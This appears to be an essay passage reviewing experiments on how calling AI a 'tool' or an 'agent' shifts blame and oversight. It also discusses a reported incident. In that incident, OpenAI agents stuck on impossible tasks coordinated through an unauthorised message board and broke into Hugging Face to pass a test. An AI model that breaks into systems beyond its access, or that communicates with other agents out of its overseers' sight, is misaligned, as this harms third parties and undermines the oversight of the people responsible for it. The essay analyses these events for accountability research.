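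Saying that AI agents have goals does not excuse anyone either. A kennel owner who knows that her dogs dig under fences when hungry is more to blame for an escape than one who doesn't. Similarly, the better OpenAI understood how its agents behaved when stuck, the less it could claim to be surprised. Nguyen and her co-authors are right about where a legal inquiry should start. Their statement that outputs are "simply the result of processes and decisions made by humans" is a weaker basis for engineering, because no one at OpenAI decided that there should be a message board, and the people who made the decisions did not foresee it.

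### The cultural technology authors on the attack

Farrell and Shalizi apply their view to these events in their October essay. They write that the break-in at Hugging Face and the mathematical proofs have unsettled people who see language models as parrots fit only for simple tasks. They are equally critical of the other side, citing Patel's comparison of OpenAI's agents to Philip of Macedon and Alexander the Great. They reply that AI is more like the Homeric songs that inspired Alexander. In a note on the essay, Farrell calls AI a "condensate of human culture" and denies that it is an individual intelligence in the making.

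Farrell and Shalizi's view that agents act out familiar stories suggests an explanation of the attack, though it is a broad comparison and not a study of the transcripts. Human writing contains many stories about gangs of hackers with lookouts, leaders and last-minute signals. An agent that found a note from another agent may have continued such a story. Some of the messages read that way, with agents telling one another to hold, asking for permission and waiting for the order to go.

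OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication grew out of training in which agents learned to work together on shared tasks, and it found that such communication became more frequent as training went on. This suggests that stories in the training text were at most part of the cause. They could have influenced the style of the messages, while rewards for teamwork could have taught the agents to send them. Researchers could try to separate the two influences by training one model without the stories and another without the rewards for teamwork, then giving both the same impossible tasks.

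The contents of the board also count against the view that models only pass on what people know. Agents posted facts about OpenAI's systems that they had discovered themselves, and later agents used those facts. The board did for the agents roughly what writing does for people, so the cultural technology framing explains fairly well how the group became more capable than its members. But the knowledge passed from agents to other agents, and no person had written it down.

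Farrell had already responded to the wider alarm in September, in Programmable Mutter's *Machine god metaphors eat your brain*. He complains that talk of machine gods leaves room for only one question, whether the god will be good or evil. He separates three ideas behind the usual fear: that intelligence greater than ours is possible, that high intelligence requires strong intentions, and that present methods lead to superintelligence. He thinks the first is extremely likely and the other two very unlikely. If their probabilities were 95, 10 and 10 per cent, and independent, the chance of all three being true would be about 1 per cent. He admits he may be wrong, and asks for several ways of thinking about AI, including his own, instead of one.

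Farrell's argument is about superintelligence, and the attack on Hugging Face did not depend on any of the three ideas being true. The agents were not superintelligent and may have had no strong intentions, but they still broke into another company while trying to pass a test. Someone who shares Farrell's low estimate therefore has as much reason as anyone else to want OpenAI's staff to stop a test when the alarm goes off.

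## Does calling AI a tool or an agent change how people judge it?

Nguyen and her co-authors object to the word "rogue" because they think it draws attention away from the company. That is partly a claim about readers, which can be tested by telling people the same story in different words. Researchers have run a few such experiments with "tool", "agent" and similar labels.

### Who deserves the money for a portrait?

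In October 2018 Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait generated by a computer program, for $432,500. The auction house had expected about $10,000. Obvious, an art collective in Paris, had chosen, printed and sold the picture, and kept all the money. It seems to have reused, with small changes, code published by Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old programmer, who was paid nothing. Christie's advertised the portrait as "not the product of a human mind".

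Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, based an experiment on this case. About 320 people, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, read a story about a picture made with AI. The story described the AI either as a tool used by a human artist or as an artist with humanlike qualities that acted independently. The picture either sold at a prestigious auction or led to a fine for breaking copyright law. Participants rated how responsible each party was, then divided $400,000 in proceeds or fines among the people involved.

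Readers of the agent version held the AI and the technologist who had created the learning algorithm more responsible, and the artist less responsible. If the two groups were the same size, these differences were 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, calculated from the published statistics. The groups differed more in how they divided the money. Readers of the agent version gave the artist about 0.6 standard deviations less and the technologist about 0.5 more. This means that about 73 per cent of them gave the artist less than the typical reader of the tool version did. Of the people involved, both groups held the artist most responsible, followed by the curator, the technologist and the crowd whose work had trained the program.

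Epstein and colleagues preregistered their tests of the AI's responsibility and the artist's share of the money, which means that they recorded their plan before collecting the data. They do not describe the results for the technologist as preregistered, so those need more caution. Still, humanlike language in this study moved responsibility from the person using the AI towards the person who had built it, which counts against the fear that such language excuses everyone involved.

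Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that their agent version not only used more humanlike language but also described an AI that did more by itself. People who blamed the artist less may have done so because the artist did less in that version, rather than because of the wording.

An AI's behaviour can affect how people assign blame even when its label stays the same. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports an experiment that varied how much agency the AI had. Between low and medium agency, participants changed how much they blamed the user and the AI, but not how much they blamed the developer. Adding a developer to the story lowered the ratings for the user but largely didn't change those for the AI. The people a story mentions may therefore affect judgements as much as what it calls the AI.

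### Changing only the name

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, changed only the name of the system they described. In the larger of their two preregistered studies, 622 people read about a worker. Either a factory's system told him which machine part to check, or a call centre's system evaluated his conversations with customers. Every description of the system said that it made the decision without human intervention. The study called the system an "algorithm", "artificial intelligence", an "automated system", a "computer program", a "robot" or a "sophisticated statistical model", and a comparison group read about a human manager instead.

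Participants trusted an "algorithm", a "robot" and a "statistical model" more than "artificial intelligence", and considered the algorithm and the statistical model fairer. But the effects don't follow a simple scale from tool to agent. "Computer program" is surely the most tool-like of these names, yet participants didn't clearly trust it more than "artificial intelligence", whereas they did trust a "robot" more. "Statistical model" got the best ratings of any system in the call centre and the worst in the factory. The names made no difference to answers on a longer questionnaire about whether the procedure was just.

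In the smaller study, 397 people each rated one of ten terms without reading about any particular system. They rated a "computer program" as easier to control and less humanlike than "artificial intelligence". The choice of term explained 14 per cent of the variation in each of these two ratings. The term had no detectable effect on whether people expected the system to do better than a human at 13 tasks, such as predicting the weather or diagnosing mental illness.

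The ratings in the smaller study may not be mistakes, because people who hear "computer program" may think of a spreadsheet, which is easier to control than most things called artificial intelligence. The larger study is better evidence that a name can affect judgement, because everyone who read about the same workplace had the same facts about the system.

Langer and colleagues also partly repeated an earlier experiment, which had found that people trusted an algorithm about as much as a human manager to assign factory work. Their own participants trusted "artificial intelligence" and an "algorithm" significantly less than the manager, but their trust in a "computer program" or a "robot" did not differ significantly from their trust in the manager. A researcher's choice of word could therefore determine whether an experiment appears to replicate, but the evidence for this is limited because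 a significant result for one word and a non-significant result for another do not establish that the two words differ.

### "Dr. A.I." and the company behind it

Petersen and Almor (2025) looked more directly at corporate blame in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*. They told 122 American students about "Dr. A.I.", a language model whose medical advice put several people in hospital and killed one. In the agent version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended a dangerous home cure". In the instrument version, the company had designed the model, and the recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I." The students rated how responsible the AI, the company and the patients were on a scale from 1 to 100.

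| Party | Average rating, agent version | Average rating, instrument version |
|---|---|---|
| Company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| AI | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| Patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

The averages were almost the same. Petersen and Almor found effects only when they took into account how much experience the students said they had with AI. Students with little experience held the AI more responsible in the agent version, while more experienced students did not.

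Petersen and Almor also conclude that the agent version led students at every level of experience to hold the company less responsible. This would support Nguyen and her co-authors, but the evidence is poor. The company's average responsibility rating was slightly higher in the agent version. In the statistical model behind the conclusion, the effect of the wording and its interaction with experience have opposite signs. That normally means an effect shrinks or reverses as experience increases, but Petersen and Almor report that it grew. They do not mention preregistering the study, and they chose their final models by comparing how well several fitted the data. In addition, only the agent version called the advice an error.

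In 2022, researchers found that factory workers considered a robot more humanlike if they read that "Paul waits patiently" during the lunch break than if they read that "UR-5" was in idle mode. Petersen and Almor note that the same researchers did not find this effect a year later with technology students. This may be because the students had more experience with robots, but the methods also differed.

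### Managers and their "AI employees"

The experiments on blame and trust asked for opinions, while *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) also measured how well people did a task. In a preregistered experiment, 813 managers in finance and human resources had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing deliberate errors. Some managers read that they had produced the drafts with an AI tool. Others read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an "AI employee" who reported to them, or from Alex, a human employee. The documents were the same in every case.

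Wiles and colleagues scored the reviews using F1, which is 2PR/(P + R). P is the share of the manager's corrections that addressed real errors, and R is the share of all the errors that the manager caught. If the documents contain 20 errors and a manager makes ten corrections, eight of which address real errors, P is 0.8, R is 0.4 and F1 is about 0.53.

Calling the AI an employee instead of a tool had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome across all the managers. Wiles and colleagues found differences only when they looked separately at managers whose firms already listed AI agents on an organisation chart. In a larger survey, 23 per cent of managers said their firms did this.

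| Outcome | No AI agents on chart: "AI tool" | Change with "AI employee" | AI agents on chart: "AI tool" | Change with "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of review (F1) | 0.49 | +0.015 | 0.44 | −0.069 |
| Managers asking for an extra review | 45% | −3 points | 50% | +22 points |
| Accountability managers gave themselves | 62% | +1 point | 51% | −9 points |
| Accountability managers gave the AI | 12% | +2 points | 19% | +8 points |

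Wiles and colleagues think the label matters only where a firm has made it credible. This is plausible because "AI employee" may sound like a joke to a manager whose firm has none. But if 23 per cent of the 813 managers worked at firms with AI agents on their organisation charts, only about 60 of those managers read each description. The difference between the two kinds of firm is reasonably clear for accuracy and extra reviews, but statistically weak for accountability. Wiles and colleagues describe the outcomes as preregistered, but do not say this about the comparison between firms. They also did not randomly assign which firms had AI agents on their charts, although they report that none of firm size, industry or the managers' own use of AI produced the same pattern.

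Besides the label, the descriptions differed in how long managers had worked with the AI. Managers had "recently started using" the AI tool, while ALEX-3 had been on their team for six months. A manager could reasonably check a colleague of six months less closely than new software.

The extra reviews were not necessarily a failure of oversight, because managers earned money for requesting one if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost money if they had caught most. At firms with AI agents on the organizational chart, managers who read about an AI employee made the right choice about 17 percentage points more often. They caught fewer errors but were more likely to get help when they needed it. In a real firm, the overall effect would depend on how good the extra reviewer was.

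Business publications have made the result sound more general. The Boston Consulting Group, where several of the researchers work, summarises *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) as finding that managers identified 18 per cent fewer errors when the AI was an employee. The figure matches the fall in the share of errors caught at firms with AI agents on their organisation charts, but the summary does not mention that the fall was limited to those firms. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* reports that managers review an AI system's work less carefully as soon as they start to think of it as a coworker, but this was not true of managers in general in the March 2026 draft.

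Fuller (2026), in *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, gives the opposite advice. He recommends treating AI agents more like employees, with defined roles, clear limits and regular evaluation, partly because he expects people to adopt them more readily that way. He argues for this but does not test it in an experiment. The two positions overlap, because Fuller wants people to remain responsible, and Wiles and colleagues recommend giving every AI agent a human owner who answers for its work. A firm could do both without calling the software an employee.

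### Persuasive labels and accurate ones

A label that makes people blame a company more improves their judgement only if they would otherwise blame it too little. Suppose readers give the company behind Dr. A.I. 70 per cent of the responsibility when the system is called a tool, and 60 per cent when it is called an agent. If the company skipped its safety tests and deserves 80 per cent, "tool" brings readers closer to the right answer. If the company had warned patients clearly, and most of the fault lay with a website that removed the warning, it might deserve only 30 per cent. "Agent" would then bring readers closer, even with the same 10-point difference between the labels.

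None of the experiments on blame had a correct answer to compare with the ratings. Epstein and colleagues say they are reporting what participants think, not how anyone should assign responsibility. Their results also show why we shouldn't assume that "tool" is always the more accurate word. Someone who thinks Barrat deserved a share of the money for *Edmond de Belamy* might prefer the agent version, because it moved money from the artist to the technologist, while someone who thinks Obvious earned its money would prefer the tool version.

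The experiment with managers does have right answers, because the researchers put the errors in the documents. It can show whether a label makes people better at reviewing, but not whether managers were wrong to give the AI some of the accountability. Wiles and colleagues point out that nobody can discipline an AI system as an employer disciplines a person. This is a good reason for a firm to keep a human accountable, even if its managers feel that the AI shares the accountability.

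Researchers could test the accuracy of labels more directly by asking factual questions. They could describe the payments company's overnight update, calling the system a tool in one version and an agent in the other, then ask whether the system could publish code without approval, who had given it access and who could have stopped it. The label that produced more correct answers would be more accurate for that case. The result might differ between questions, since "tool" may remind people that somebody owns the system but also lead them to underestimate what it can do without that person.

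None of these experiments tested the phrases "cultural technology" or "normal technology", and none measured support for regulation, so claims about how either phrase would affect policy rest on argument. The results for "tool" and "agent" are a poor guide because they concern particular systems, while Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal technology" to describe AI as a whole. The Jotwell reviewer's prediction that readers would misunderstand "normal" would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could give people the same summary of Narayanan and Kapoor's position, with or without the word, and ask whether the two expect AI's effects to be small. People who answered yes would have misunderstood the position, even if the word had also made them more willing to support the policies Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.
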